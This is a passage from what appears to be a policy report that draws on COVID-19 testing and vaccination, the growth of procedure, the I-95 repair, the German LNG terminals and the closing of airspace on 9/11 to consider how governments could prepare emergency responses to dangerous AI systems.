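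South Korea's preparations began after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus. One traveller started a chain of infections that reached 186 people and killed 36, and the government had no approved test that private laboratories could use. It then created an emergency approval procedure, which it first used in 2016 for the Zika virus. Getting private laboratories to start testing took about 60 days for Zika and 10 days for COVID-19 in 2020. Park and colleagues, who work for the country's disease agency, attribute the improvement to reusing the procedure and to the similarity of the two tests. They warn that the process would take longer for an unfamiliar pathogen or in a country without its own manufacturers.

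By the start of March 2020, South Korea had tested more than 90,000 people, over a thousand times as many per head as the United States. *Evaluation of Four Commercial Kits for SARS-CoV-2 Real-Time Reverse-Transcription Polymerase Chain Reaction* reports that the country had tested 369,530 people by 28 March, and that its emergency procedure approved kits without a clinical trial. The government accepted the risk of skipping trials and limited it by comparing results between laboratories. Testing helped the country control its first wave, as did aggressive contact tracing, which relied on tests to identify infected people.

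A good test was not enough to track the virus in Britain either. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (November 2026), as summarised in Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, the country had a reliable test in January 2020 but lacked coordinated laboratory capacity, and stopped widespread community testing by March. For the rest of the first wave, ministers had little data on how quickly the virus was spreading.

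### From genome to vaccine in 334 days

A new vaccine usually takes 10 to 20 years to develop, according to Hallett's *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, which introduced the British inquiry's April 2026 report on vaccines and treatments. The American company Pfizer and the German company BioNTech developed their COVID-19 vaccine in less than a year.

| Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | Date in 2020 | Days since previous step |
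| --- | --- | --- |
| Publication of the genome | 12 January | |
| Start of the large trial | 27 July | 197 |
| First results | 9 November | 105 |
| Application to the FDA | 20 November | 11 |
| US emergency authorisation | 11 December | 21 |

British regulators authorised the same vaccine on 2 December, 325 days after the genome appeared. This was the first authorisation anywhere based on a completed large trial, though Russia and China had already allowed some people to have other vaccines. The former health secretary told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the first patient outside a trial received the newly authorised vaccine in Coventry on 8 December.

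The legal step was short in both the United States and Britain. The FDA took 21 days, about 6 per cent of the total, and spent part of that time analysing the data itself and holding a public meeting of outside advisers. British officials finished sooner partly because they used a rolling review, in which the regulator examines trial data as the company produces them. Pfizer spent most of the 11 days before it applied to the FDA waiting to meet a safety rule that at least half of the participants be followed for two months after their last dose.

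Officials could not have shortened the 105-day trial by much, because the researchers had to wait for enough volunteers to catch COVID-19. Roughly 43,000 people received either the vaccine or a placebo. In the final count, 162 people in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccinated group had fallen ill. With groups of equal size, the vaccine's efficacy is 1 − 8/162, or about 95 per cent. The autumn wave of infections sped up the trial, which would have taken much longer in a country that had suppressed the virus.

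### What Operation Warp Speed contributed

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. The programme put the health and defence departments' vaccine work under one team, led by Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, and Gustave Perna, an army general who specialised in logistics. Slaoui and Perna could settle questions about science, money and transport that would otherwise have passed between agencies.

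Vaccine manufacturers normally finish one stage before paying for the next. They test a vaccine for safety in dozens of people, try doses in hundreds, run a trial in tens of thousands, and build a factory only when they expect approval. Waiting limits their losses, because most candidates fail. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) that companies combined or overlapped the trial stages and began large-scale manufacturing before the trials had finished. The trials still had to answer the usual safety questions, but taxpayers carried much of the cost of a failure.

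The programme also backed six vaccine candidates. As an illustration, if each had a 30 per cent chance of working and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed would be 88 per cent (1 − 0.7⁶). But vaccines built the same way may fail for the same reason, so the team picked two from each of three technologies. Two of the six had American authorisation by the end of 2020 and a third by the end of February 2021.

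Officials fitted the contracts to what each company needed. Pfizer wanted a guaranteed buyer but no development money, so in July 2020 the government promised $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the FDA authorised them. Moderna, a smaller company that had never brought a product to market, received federal money for its trials as well as an order. The Pfizer agreement was a type exempt from most federal purchasing rules, which allowed faster negotiation but less scrutiny. GAO later found that the health department had recorded some agreements of this type as ordinary contracts, making the spending harder to track.

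Some of the most useful help was mundane. GAO reports that officials sped up visas for foreign technicians who had to install equipment, and lent 16 defence staff to two factories short of quality inspectors. The legal dispute that had delayed the swine flu vaccine in 1976 did not recur, because a 2005 law let the health secretary protect manufacturers from lawsuits by issuing a declaration. The secretary did so in March 2020, months before a vaccine was available.

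Working in parallel also had dangers. A factory in Baltimore was making two companies' vaccines at once when an ingredient of one contaminated up to 15 million doses of the other. People under pressure had put two processes in one building that they would normally have separated, a mistake also suspected at the CDC a year earlier.

It is hard to say how much time Operation Warp Speed saved, but enthusiasts credit it with too much. Researchers had been working on mRNA vaccines for decades, and Hallett notes that many early ones were meant to treat cancer. An mRNA vaccine against a virus carries genetic instructions for making a piece of it, so a company can design one as soon as it has the genome, without growing the virus. Scientists had also learned from earlier work on MERS how to hold the coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognise. Moderna gave its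 vaccine to the first volunteer on 16 March, 64 days after the genome appeared and two months before Warp Speed existed.

Federal scientists helped design Moderna's vaccine, so the American government also deserves credit for the early speed, though for its long-term research rather than its emergency programme, Operation Warp Speed. The first vaccine authorised, Pfizer's, owed little to Warp Speed's development funding. The programme's clearest contributions were Moderna's large trial and the stock of finished doses. Trucks left with the first of 2.9 million Pfizer doses two days after the FDA's decision. A company that waited for permission before manufacturing would still have had months of work to do.

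Britain had a similar arrangement, though no army general helped run it. Its Vaccine Taskforce was a temporary unit inside the business department, according to evidence given to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. It too paid for several vaccines knowing that some would fail. England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland bought vaccines together, which strengthened their bargaining position and helped recruit more varied trial volunteers, according to *Chapter 9* of the government's own technical report. Two countries with different institutions arrived at nearly the same method, which is some evidence that the method mattered more than the people in charge.

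### The first ten weeks of vaccination

All four places below had the Pfizer vaccine from the first day of their vaccination campaigns. The table gives rounded figures from the daily national counts that the research site Our World in Data collected, with time measured from the start of each place's campaign.

| | First vaccinations | Doses per 100 people after ten weeks | Who gave the vaccine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
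| Israel | 19 December 2020 | about 87 | Four national health funds |
| United Kingdom | 8 December 2020 | about 24 | The public health services of its four nations |
| United States | 14 December 2020 | about 19 | States, counties, hospitals and pharmacies |
| European Union | 27 December 2020 | about 9 | 27 national systems |

Israel gave an average of about 1.2 doses per 100 people a day, near the bottom of the range of estimates for New York in 1947. The United States averaged just under 0.3, close to the rate of the swine flu programme.

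Late orders are often given as the reason for Europe's slow start to vaccination, and they explain much of it. The European Commission negotiated for all 27 member states and signed with Pfizer in November 2020, four months after Britain and the United States. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2022 that the EU had started buying later than both countries and then suffered serious shortages in early 2021. AstraZeneca, on which many governments were relying, delivered about 30 million of the 120 million doses the EU had expected by the end of March. European regulators had also authorised the Pfizer vaccine 19 days after British regulators did.

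Israel announced its order for Pfizer's vaccine in November 2020, about a week before the EU signed its own. Israel had advantages that a larger buyer could not copy. Enough doses for its nine million people were a small part of Pfizer's output, and in return it offered the company detailed data on how the vaccine performed in a whole country. It also reportedly paid more per dose. Pfizer could not have favoured all of its customers in this way at once.

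Besides facing supply problems, some EU countries were slow to use the doses they had. France vaccinated about 500 people in its first week, and the Netherlands did not start until 6 January, though both had vaccine in freezers by then.

Israel could use its doses quickly because every resident belongs by law to one of four health funds, which run clinics and keep electronic records. The funds could look up members' ages and illnesses, text them appointments and see who had not come. Eligibility rules were also simple. Health workers and everyone over 60 qualified at the start, and by early February so did anyone aged 16 or over. Clinics with doses left at closing time could give them to almost anybody, so few were wasted. Israel's vaccination figures leave out most Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza, where vaccination started later and was much slower.

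Britain had a similar advantage on a larger scale. The National Health Service has a record for nearly every resident, and seven regional directors organised delivery in England through existing local services, according to a submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. When the inquiry published its vaccine report, Prime Minister Starmer (2026) credited universal public health systems with making it possible to reach the whole population. The comparison with other countries supports his point, although a head of government may be expected to praise the health service.

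Britain vaccinated people mostly in order of age, which staff could check in seconds. At the end of December the government also decided to give second doses up to 12 weeks after the first, instead of three weeks, to give more people some protection sooner. As a result, nearly all of Britain's 24 doses per 100 people had gone to different people. In the United States, which kept to the shorter interval, 19 doses per 100 people had reached only about 13 of them. Britain's decision was a scientific risk, because the Pfizer vaccine's trial had not tested the longer interval, but it cost nothing and took effect almost immediately.

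By July 2021 about 87 per cent of adults in England had received at least one dose. Hallett finds that uptake was lower in poorer areas and in some ethnic minority communities, and attributes this to safety concerns and distrust of authority. Fast delivery reached willing people first but did much less to persuade the others. The inquiry also criticises Britain's compensation scheme for people injured by a vaccine as insufficiently supportive.

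### Twenty million by the end of December

American officials said in the autumn of 2020 that they would vaccinate 20 million people by the end of the year. On 30 December the CDC reported that 2.8 million had been vaccinated, or 14 per cent of the goal. Records that arrived late raised the number, but it remained far below the target.

Manufacturing explains part of the shortfall. Pfizer had halved its production forecast for the year, and by 30 December the government had distributed 12.4 million doses. Even if clinics had used every dose, the country would have missed the goal by more than a third, but they had used less than a quarter of their supply.

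Warp Speed's planners focused mostly on storing the vaccine and shipping it to the right places, and they did this well. States and counties had to find people, check whether they qualified, book their appointments and staff the clinics, and many were also dealing with the worst wave of the pandemic so far. In September 2020 GAO had urged the federal health department to set a date for publishing a national plan that covered administering the vaccine as well as distributing it. States asked for about $8.4 billion for their part of the work. They had received about $340 million by mid-December, and Congress approved billions more on 21 December, a week after the first shot.

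Eligibility rules slowed vaccination further. The first group was health workers and nursing home residents, who had good claims to priority but were slow to reach. Pharmacy companies had to arrange visits to thousands of homes and get consent from residents or their relatives, while doses set aside for residents sat in storage. In January the federal government urged states to open vaccination to everyone over 65. Some did so before they had working booking systems, and elderly people queued overnight or spent days refreshing websites.

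The organisation of American vaccinations improved fairly quickly. By 22 February 2021 clinics had used about 85 per cent of the doses delivered to them, so production had become the main limit, and in April the country was giving more than three million doses a day. Much of the American delay therefore came from local preparation that planners could have started in the autumn of 2020, while the trials were still running. This would have cost far less than the billions of dollars they spent to overlap manufacturing with the trials.

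### Law, supply and organisation

Law was the main obstacle only for American laboratories in February 2020, and an agency removed it in a day once it chose to. In other cases, laws passed after earlier emergencies had already shortened the legal stage. South Korea had an approval procedure created after MERS, and the United States had protection against lawsuits. Supply limited the pace of vaccination in the EU for most of early 2021 and in the United States from about February 2021. How soon each country could use what it already had depended on how well it was organised. Poor organisation explains the problems with the American test, Britain's lack of laboratories and the doses left unused in December 2020.

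The CDC's test is the most relevant example for AI emergencies, because for most of February 2020 a single laboratory made the test and was the only place able to use it. A control point speeds up a response, but if the only permitted remedy also comes from one place, one mistake there can halt the response. A state that allowed only one institute to certify a repaired AI system as safe would run the same risk. South Korea avoided it by publishing a standard for COVID-19 tests and letting several manufacturers meet it.

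This kind of preparation has to be maintained. Hallett lists the temporary taskforces, early funding and quick trial approvals among what worked in Britain, and says of the capability behind them, "We must not allow it to wither." South Korea's ten-day expansion came less than five years after MERS, and the country had already used the procedure once in between.

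## How procedure accumulates, and what happens when it is suspended

The FDA rule that kept American laboratories from testing patients in February 2020 had a sensible purpose, since inaccurate tests do harm. Most layers of procedure start for similarly sensible reasons. Something goes wrong or somebody sues, and a legislature, court or agency adds a review or an approval to prevent a repeat. Each may take only days or weeks, and few people add up the total delay until there is an emergency.

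### Why agencies add steps and seldom remove them

An official who drops a check will take the blame if the failure it was meant to prevent returns. Keeping the check delays thousands of people slightly, and hardly anyone can trace the delay to one decision. Each check also gains defenders, such as the staff who run it, the consultants who prepare the documents and the groups that use it to make themselves heard.

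Congress passed the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, for example, to spare people and businesses from filling in government forms. A federal agency that wants to ask ten or more of them the same questions must normally invite public comment for 60 days, then for another 30, and get approval from the White House budget office. In 2016, after this requirement had hindered research during disease outbreaks, Congress let the health secretary waive it in a public health emergency. An agency that wanted to ask twenty AI developers about the same fault could not use that waiver. Unless another exception applied, it would have to request emergency clearance.

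Courts add steps too. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. If the effects are likely to be significant, the agency must write an environmental impact statement. The act does not forbid harmful projects, but opponents can sue over a poor study. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that some lower courts turned the study requirement into a powerful tool for defeating projects. When a judge rejects a statement for leaving something out, other agencies have reason to cover that subject and anything else a judge might ask about. ACORE, a renewable energy trade association, says in its *Permitting Comments for Senate Environment and Public Works Committee* that the need to "litigation-proof" reviews often lengthens them.

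Some procedure accumulates for reasons unrelated to failures or lawsuits. Paul Light, a scholar of public administration, has counted the management layers at the top of the US government for decades. In 1981 only one cabinet secretary had a chief of staff, he writes in Brookings' *Federal bloat is at a 60-year high*. By 2020 all 15 did, and 14 of those chiefs had deputies. Light attributes this to organisations copying one another's structures when they face similar pressures.

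### What the measurements show

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layers of senior federal management | 17 in 1960 | 83 in 2020 |
| Senior leaders in those layers | 451 in 1960 | 4,886 in 2020 |
| Average time to hire a federal employee | about 97 days in fiscal 2021 | 101 days in fiscal 2023 |
| Median time to complete an impact statement | 3.6 years in 2019 | 2.2 years in 2024 |

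The figures for 1960 come from Light's *People On People On People*. Light counts each distinct rank of job title across the whole government as a layer, so no document passes through all 83. He also warns that a switch from printed to online directories may have inflated the recent number of leaders, though not the number of layers. A more relevant figure for emergencies is the 18 layers that separated the top of the health department from the protective equipment in the national stockpile during COVID-19. A request that spent one working day at each layer would take almost four weeks, although people skip layers in a crisis.

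Federal hiring is slow, but its speed has not changed much lately. The average hire took four days longer in 2023 than in 2021, according to FEDmanager's *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines*. The government's goal is 80 days. Even GAO, the federal auditor, took about 103 days to fill its most important jobs in fiscal 2024, its inspector general (GAO OIG) found.

The time governments take to buy things varies widely. In 2018 congressional auditors looked at 129 contracts for weapons systems and found that the time from the request for bids to the award ranged from less than a month to more than four years.

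The environmental figures are not consistent with steady decline. In *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the reviews, examined 1,903 statements. Agencies finished 118 of them within a year, but 15 took between 13 and 14 years. Such slow cases pull the average above the median. For 2010 to 2018, the Council on Environmental Quality (2020) reported an average of 4.5 years and a median of 3.5, measured to the final decision rather than to the finished statement.

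Length is another common complaint. Statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged about 660 pages, although under council rules dating from 1978, 150 should normally be enough. But only about 1 per cent of environmental reviews need a full statement. Most projects go through a shorter assessment, which took the transport department 9.6 months on average, or belong to a category the agency has already excused from detailed study.

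### The changes of 2023 to 2025

In 2023 Congress set the first statutory deadlines for reviews under the 1970 National Environmental Policy Act, giving agencies two years for an environmental impact statement and one for a shorter assessment. In early 2025 the Trump administration withdrew the Council on Environmental Quality's government-wide regulations, which dated from 1978, and left each agency to write its own. That April the interior department announced an emergency procedure for energy and mining projects, under which it aimed to finish impact statements in about 28 days. A determined government can therefore remove procedure on a large scale, though the act and the right to sue remain.

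On 29 May 2025 the Supreme Court made those lawsuits harder to win. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal railway regulator had approved it in December 2021 after preparing a review of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court found the review inadequate, partly because it did not fully examine the drilling and refining the line might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0, calling the act a "procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". It held that the regulator did not have to study projects separate in time and place from the railway, and that judges must give agencies substantial deference on such questions, as ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* summarises. A defective review also no longer necessarily invalidates the approval,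 according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision*.

The railway's opponents lost, but the litigation continued for more than three years after the approval. Whether the ruling speeds up other projects depends on how lower courts apply it and whether agency lawyers feel safe enough to let their colleagues write less. The median had already fallen to 2.2 years before any of the 2025 changes.

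### Is procedure to blame?

*The Procedure Fetish* (2019), by Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, makes the best-known case against accumulated procedure. Bagley starts by asking why liberals, who want agencies to act, defend so much procedure when Republicans who want weaker agencies keep proposing more of it to tie agencies down. He also describes this puzzle in a post on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment.

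Bagley rejects the two usual defenses of procedure, that it makes unelected officials legitimate and that it stops industries from capturing their regulators. He argues that people also judge an agency by whether it does its job promptly and fairly, so a slow agency loses legitimacy however many hearings it holds. And the companies that might capture a regulator can best afford the lawyers to exploit comment periods and lawsuits. He does not want to abolish procedure, but he wants its supporters to show the benefits and drawbacks of each requirement.

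Jennifer Pahlka, who helped set up the federal government's digital service, focuses on what happens to rules inside an agency. Her book *Recoding America* (2023) describes her work on California's backlog of unemployment claims in 2020. One claims specialist who had been there for 17 years kept calling himself the new guy, but the colleagues who really knew the rules had been there for 25 or more. Pahlka argues that rules get stricter as they pass down the hierarchy. A law's general aim becomes guidance, the guidance becomes a checklist, and junior staff learn that following the checklist is safer than getting a good result. If she is right, repealing a rule at the top may change little until somebody rewrites the checklist.

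In the 2013 essay *Kludgeocracy in America*, the political scientist Steven Teles compares American policy to software that programmers have patched again and again. He argues that the rules are so complicated because a bill must get past many committees, two chambers of Congress and often the states, and anyone able to block it can demand something in return for letting it through. On this account, the concessions needed to reach agreement add complexity, so it will come back after any clean-up.

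In *Why Nothing Works* (2025), Marc Dunkelman recounts how American progressives built powerful public agencies, then turned against them after officials such as New York's Robert Moses drove motorways through people's neighbourhoods. Progressives gave citizens and courts more ways to stop a project, but gave nobody clear authority to weigh the objections and decide. Dunkelman would still let people object, but would make somebody responsible for the decision. Of the four arguments, his applies most directly to emergencies, because uncertainty about who may decide can use up the first day.

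These ideas have spread widely. Liberals including Pahlka and the journalist Ezra Klein have embraced Bagley's argument, according to an essay from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. But there are good replies to the argument.

One argument for procedure is that it prevents waste and favouritism. A review of Bagley's article on the legal site Jotwell lists the standard reasons for procedure as legitimacy, preventing capture and public participation. Britain's experience in 2020 gives them some support. The government bought protective equipment for hospitals without competitive bidding. Companies recommended by ministers, members of parliament and officials went into a priority lane, where about one in ten won a contract, compared with fewer than one in a hundred elsewhere. A court later found the lane unlawful. By early 2022 the health department had written off almost £9 billion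 of the roughly £12 billion it spent on equipment in the first year. More than half of that loss came from falling prices rather than bad suppliers or unusable goods, so it is easy to overstate what ordinary bidding would have saved. Hospitals also needed equipment within days, which a competition of the usual length could not have provided.

Others reply that agencies are slow because they lack people and money. The Center for Progressive Reform, a research group that supports regulation, concluded from a review of the evidence that environmental review is rarely the main cause of a project's delay. This can't be settled from the official data, because a review may stop for months when the developer runs out of money or changes the design, and agencies don't consistently record such pauses. The defenders of procedure do have some support in the time agencies take to make a decision after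 finishing a statement. They must wait at least 30 days, but the median wait is 2.8 months, so most of it is due to something other than that rule.

Hiring shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. A process map from the Federation of American Scientists (2024) reports that 26 per cent of federal hiring managers did not know about the faster hiring methods the law already allowed. Better-staffed personnel offices might have informed them, but slow hiring is itself one reason offices are short of staff. Political decisions can also reduce staff much faster than hiring procedures can replace them. More than 300,000 people left the federal government in 2025, according to WTOP's *OPM chief touts hiring push after 300,000 worker departures last year* (2026).

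Comparisons between countries also suggest that procedure only partly explains how fast states build. Spain and Germany follow the same European directives on environmental assessment and public contracts. Madrid built a 41-kilometre metro line in about three years, opening it in 2003, while Berlin's new airport opened in 2020, 14 years after construction began. Much of the Berlin delay came from a faulty fire-safety system and poor management. These examples show that countries with similar legal duties can build at very different speeds, though two projects are not a systematic comparison.

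### Interstate 95, June 2023

On 11 June 2023, a petrol tanker overturned and burned beneath Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The northbound bridge collapsed, and the heat damaged the southbound one too badly to use. About 160,000 vehicles a day had crossed them. The next day, Governor Josh Shapiro said that even a temporary road would take around three months, but it opened 12 days after the collapse.

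Governor Shapiro's emergency proclamation waived bidding and contracting procedures, along with other legal formalities, and released $7 million. It would lapse after 21 days unless the legislature extended it (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, *Governor Shapiro Signs Proclamation of Disaster Emergency*). Shapiro later gave the proclamation much of the credit for the quick rebuilding of I-95. MONTCO.Today's *How Pennsylvania Rebuilt I-95 in 12 Days and What We Learned* (2023) reports his account that project managers had the power to make decisions and permits moved quickly.

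The first day went differently, according to *The Collapse of I-95* (Buckley, Filshill and Abazi, 2025), a chronology by the state's district engineer and two of the companies involved. A police officer reported the fire at 6:19 in the morning. At 9:00, state transport officials met two contractors and agreed that one would demolish the bridges and the other would build a temporary road. Demolition began at noon, 24 hours before the governor signed the proclamation.

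The waiver therefore can't explain the fast start, though officials may have been expecting it. Demolition could begin because the first contractor, Abbonizio, was already rebuilding the adjoining interchange for the state. The second, Buckley, was working about a mile to the south. Hill International, which managed construction on that stretch of the highway, says using existing contracts removed the need for procurement. Hill still had the drawings of the destroyed bridge and delivered them that day.

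The waiver probably mattered more for the temporary road. ACEC's *I-95 Bridge Collapse* (2024), a set of slides about the project, dates the road contract from 12 June, the day of the proclamation. Ordinary bidding would have taken longer than the whole job. Some requirements remained. According to the slides, one firm prepared the environmental clearance documents, although federal rules already excuse most emergency road repairs from a full impact statement.

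The engineers also chose an easier task than replacing the bridge. They filled the gap beneath it and paved over the top. Two sewers ran underneath, so they used foamed glass, which weighs about a sixth as much as ordinary fill. A supplier near Philadelphia made it, and the state had already used it at an adjacent site. An engineer told ENR that using concrete barriers already cast for another state project saved weeks (*How Philadelphia I-95 Span Destroyed by Fire Reopened in Just 12 Days*). Crews worked around the clock in 12-hour shifts, and federal officials promised to cover the cost.

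Other American cities have made comparable repairs quickly. Oakland replaced a collapsed motorway ramp in 26 days, and Atlanta replaced part of Interstate 85 in 43, according to PBS. Georgia's officials had expected the Atlanta job to take three to six months. They too shortened procurement, but they also offered the contractor millions of dollars to finish early, Axios reported in *Temp fix of I-95 opening in warp speed* (2023).

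The temporary road that Philadelphia opened in 12 days had six narrow lanes instead of eight full ones. The permanent bridge took until May 2024, even though the steel arrived in under three months instead of the usual nine to twelve.

### Wilhelmshaven, 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Germany depended heavily on Russian gas and had no terminal for importing liquefied gas by sea. Three days later Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced two terminals, one at the North Sea port of Wilhelmshaven. It was the quickest kind to build, a moored ship that turns the liquid back into gas and needs only a jetty, pipelines and power lines. Workers finished these in 194 days, and Scholz opened the terminal on 17 December, less than ten months after his announcement.

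Parliament passed a law to speed up such projects, the LNG Acceleration Act, a week after its first reading, according to Bird & Bird's *Hydrogen infrastructure on a detour* (2022). The minister responsible, Robert Habeck, wanted permits in weeks instead of months or years and proposed cutting German standards to the minimum that the EU required, Clean Energy Wire reported. The text, the *Gesetz zur Beschleunigung des Einsatzes verflüssigten Erdgases* (2022), from the Bundesministerium der Justiz, made these changes:

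- Authorities had to skip the environmental impact assessment for floating terminals if faster approval could help to prevent or manage a gas crisis. They still had to publish the draft decision and the main documents for four days.
- The public had one week to inspect an application, normally a month, and one more week to object.
- Construction could begin before the application was complete if the authority expected to approve it.
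- Public buyers could negotiate without an open competition, and with a single company if no other could do the work in time.
- A lawsuit no longer halted work automatically, and all disputes went straight to the Federal Administrative Court.

In June 2023, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht upheld the main exemption, ruling in *Planfeststellung einer LNG-Anbindungsleitung* (2023) that omitting the impact assessment did not breach EU law.

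These waivers were probably necessary for opening that winter. Tesla waited about 27 months for the final permit for its car factory near Berlin, often cited as a very fast German project, although it built most of the factory in the meantime under provisional permissions. An impact assessment for a coastal site often needs wildlife surveys in several seasons. The legal scholar Bernd Holznagel notes in *Die Beschleunigung des LNG-Ausbaus* that authorities increasingly allowed construction to start early and that this apparently saved time. The campaign group Deutsche Umwelthilfe (2026), which opposes the terminals, doubts that dropping the assessment saved any time.

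Even so, construction at Wilhelmshaven began before the act passed on 24 May. IRS Aktuell (2025), a German research institute's magazine, dates the start to April in one place and 5 May in another. Uniper, the energy company in charge, had a head start because it had earlier planned a terminal there, which it dropped as unprofitable. It had also already chartered two suitable ships, ENR reported that summer. The regional economy minister credited the early choice of site and the existing port, according to IENE's *Germany Inaugurates First New LNG Terminal*.

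Later terminals under the same act give a better test, because the waivers stayed in place while other conditions changed.

| Floating terminal | Starting point | In operation | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wilhelmshaven 1 | Announced February 2022 | December 2022 | 10 months |
| Mukran, on the island of Rügen | Announced February 2023 | August 2024 | 18 months |
| Wilhelmshaven 2 | Construction began June 2023 | August 2025 | 26 months |

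The waivers did not make either the Mukran terminal or the second Wilhelmshaven terminal fast to build. Mukran, on the island of Rügen, needed a pipeline of about 50 kilometres, and its promoters had to change the site after the first plan provoked large protests. Tourism mattered more on Rügen than in industrial Wilhelmshaven, and by summer 2023 residents no longer believed that gas might run out. The second Wilhelmshaven terminal had practical problems, including one with a power line, according to heise online's *Second LNG terminal in Wilhelmshaven delayed*. Its operator, DET, began commercial service at the end of August 2025.

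Speed also had drawbacks, though people disagree about how serious they were. The first Wilhelmshaven ship discharged chlorine near a protected coastal area. Deutsche Umwelthilfe sued over this and lost in December 2024. The IRS researchers argue that building before the law was ready convinced opponents that officials had decided everything in advance, and that less consultation can lead to expensive planning mistakes. Mukran has used less than a tenth of its permitted capacity. That is weak evidence against building the first terminal, because nobody knew in 2022 how cold the winter would be or how much gas would arrive from elsewhere, but it is better evidence against extending the emergency law to Mukran in July 2023. Most of the act expired in June 2025, but it allows terminals to import gas until the end of 2043.

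### What a waiver cannot supply

In both cases, governments removed approvals within a day or a few months and then relied on capacity that already existed. Philadelphia's contractors had people and machines beside the bridge before the fire because they had won nearby work through the usual slow procurement process. That work was part of a programme that had been rebuilding the highway for years. Operation Warp Speed's flexible contracts likewise depended on companies that already knew how to develop vaccines.

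Procedure can therefore do most of its damage long before an emergency. If an agency takes 101 days to hire someone, it may give up on the best candidates and start a crisis without them. The Federation of American Scientists breaks that average into 55 days until the candidate accepts the job and 46 more until the first day of work. Even if a waiver eliminated the first 55 days, a team would arrive more than six weeks later unless the agency also sped up background checks and people could leave their old jobs at once.

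The same is true of procurement. A waiver lets an official sign a contract with a cybersecurity firm immediately, but the firm may have no free staff, no access to government systems and no idea whom to call. Records also have to exist before the emergency. Hill could supply the bridge's drawings in a day because it had kept them in order, and a government trying to stop an AI model would need an equally good record of who was running it and where.

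Several proposed laws would give officials emergency powers over AI. The value of those powers would depend on cheaper preparations, such as standing contracts, a current list of the companies that host the most capable models, and staff who have practised with those companies' engineers. Staff would also have to know that they are allowed to use the new powers. A quarter of federal hiring managers did not know about the faster hiring methods they already had, even though they were not working in an emergency.

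## The closing of American airspace on 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, landed about 4,500 aircraft in two and a half hours. Controllers tell pilots where to fly every day, so FAA managers did not have to waive any procedure. The country also needed fighter jets to intercept four hijacked airliners, but getting them required a long chain of approvals that few people had practised. The military had nine minutes' warning of the first plane and no warning of the other three.

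### From the first silence to an empty sky

American Airlines Flight 11 stopped answering controllers at 8:14. According to *We Have Some Planes*, the first chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, the Boston control centre treated this as a radio fault, which happened from time to time. At 8:21 the hijackers turned off the transponder, the device that transmits a plane's identity and altitude. Just before 8:25 one of them tried to address the passengers but broadcast to air traffic control instead, and the controller realised that the plane had been hijacked. A flight attendant had telephoned American Airlines at 8:19 to report trouble on board, but the airline did not contact the Boston centre until 8:29.

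| Time | Event | Minutes since Flight 11 went silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8:25 | Boston controller recognises a hijacking | 11 |
| 8:28 | Boston tells the FAA's national command centre | 14 |
| 8:46 | American 11 hits the World Trade Center | 32 |
| 9:03 | United 175 hits the World Trade Center | 49 |
| 9:25 | National ground stop: no civilian aircraft may take off | 71 |
| 9:37 | American 77 hits the Pentagon | 83 |
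| 9:42 | Order for all aircraft to land | 88 |
| 10:03 | United 93 crashes in Pennsylvania | 109 |
| 12:15 | Sky clear over the 48 contiguous states | 241 |

The closure spread from the north-east. According to the FAA's chronology, the Boston centre stopped departures in its region at 9:04, a minute after the second crash. Mike McCormick, who managed the New York centre, ordered the skies there cleared. He told ABC News, in *Watching Sept. 11 on a Flight Screen*, that the decision was both the hardest and the easiest to make. By 9:08 no flight in the country could take off if its route went through New York's airspace. American Airlines stopped all its departures nationwide between 9:05 and 9:10, at least 15 minutes before the government stopped everyone else's.

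At about 9:25 a manager at the command centre in Herndon, Virginia, asked FAA headquarters whether it wanted a national ground stop. The command centre ordered one while executives at headquarters were discussing it. At 9:42 the centre learned from the news that a plane had hit the Pentagon. Ben Sliney, on his first day as national operations manager, then ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport.

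Accounts differ on who ordered the planes to land, when the order came, and how many planes were in the air. The FAA puts the order at 9:45, and the transport department at first said that its secretary, Norman Mineta, had ordered all planes down at 9:25, according to the trade magazine AIN (2007). The commission's reconstruction supports Sliney. An early estimate put 4,300 planes in the air, the FAA's head told Congress there were 4,873, and CNN (2002) reported more than 6,000. The FAA later settled on 4,546. AIN also mentions reports of planes landing as late as 2:07 p.m., so a few may have landed after the official finishing time.

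Levin (2002) reports in *For air traffic controllers, a historic achievement* that almost three-quarters of the planes landed within an hour of the order.

The closure is not known to have prevented an attack. Hijackers had seized all four planes by 9:28, and McCormick told CNN that nobody could ever prove whether the closure had stopped other attacks. A warning to pilots might have done more. The Boston centre asked Herndon at 9:07 to tell crews to secure their cockpits, but the commission found no evidence that Herndon did so. A United Airlines dispatcher began sending warnings on his own initiative at 9:19. United 93 received one at 9:24, and its puzzled captain asked for confirmation two minutes before the hijackers attacked.

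In the 9/11 Commission's *Twelfth Public Hearing* (2004), Sliney said he would have stopped traffic sooner had he known that hijackers might be able to fly the planes. In August 2001, an FBI office had reported that it suspected a man who had sought flight training of plotting to seize an airliner. Monte Belger, the FAA's acting deputy head, testified that he never received that information.

### Why an unrehearsed order worked

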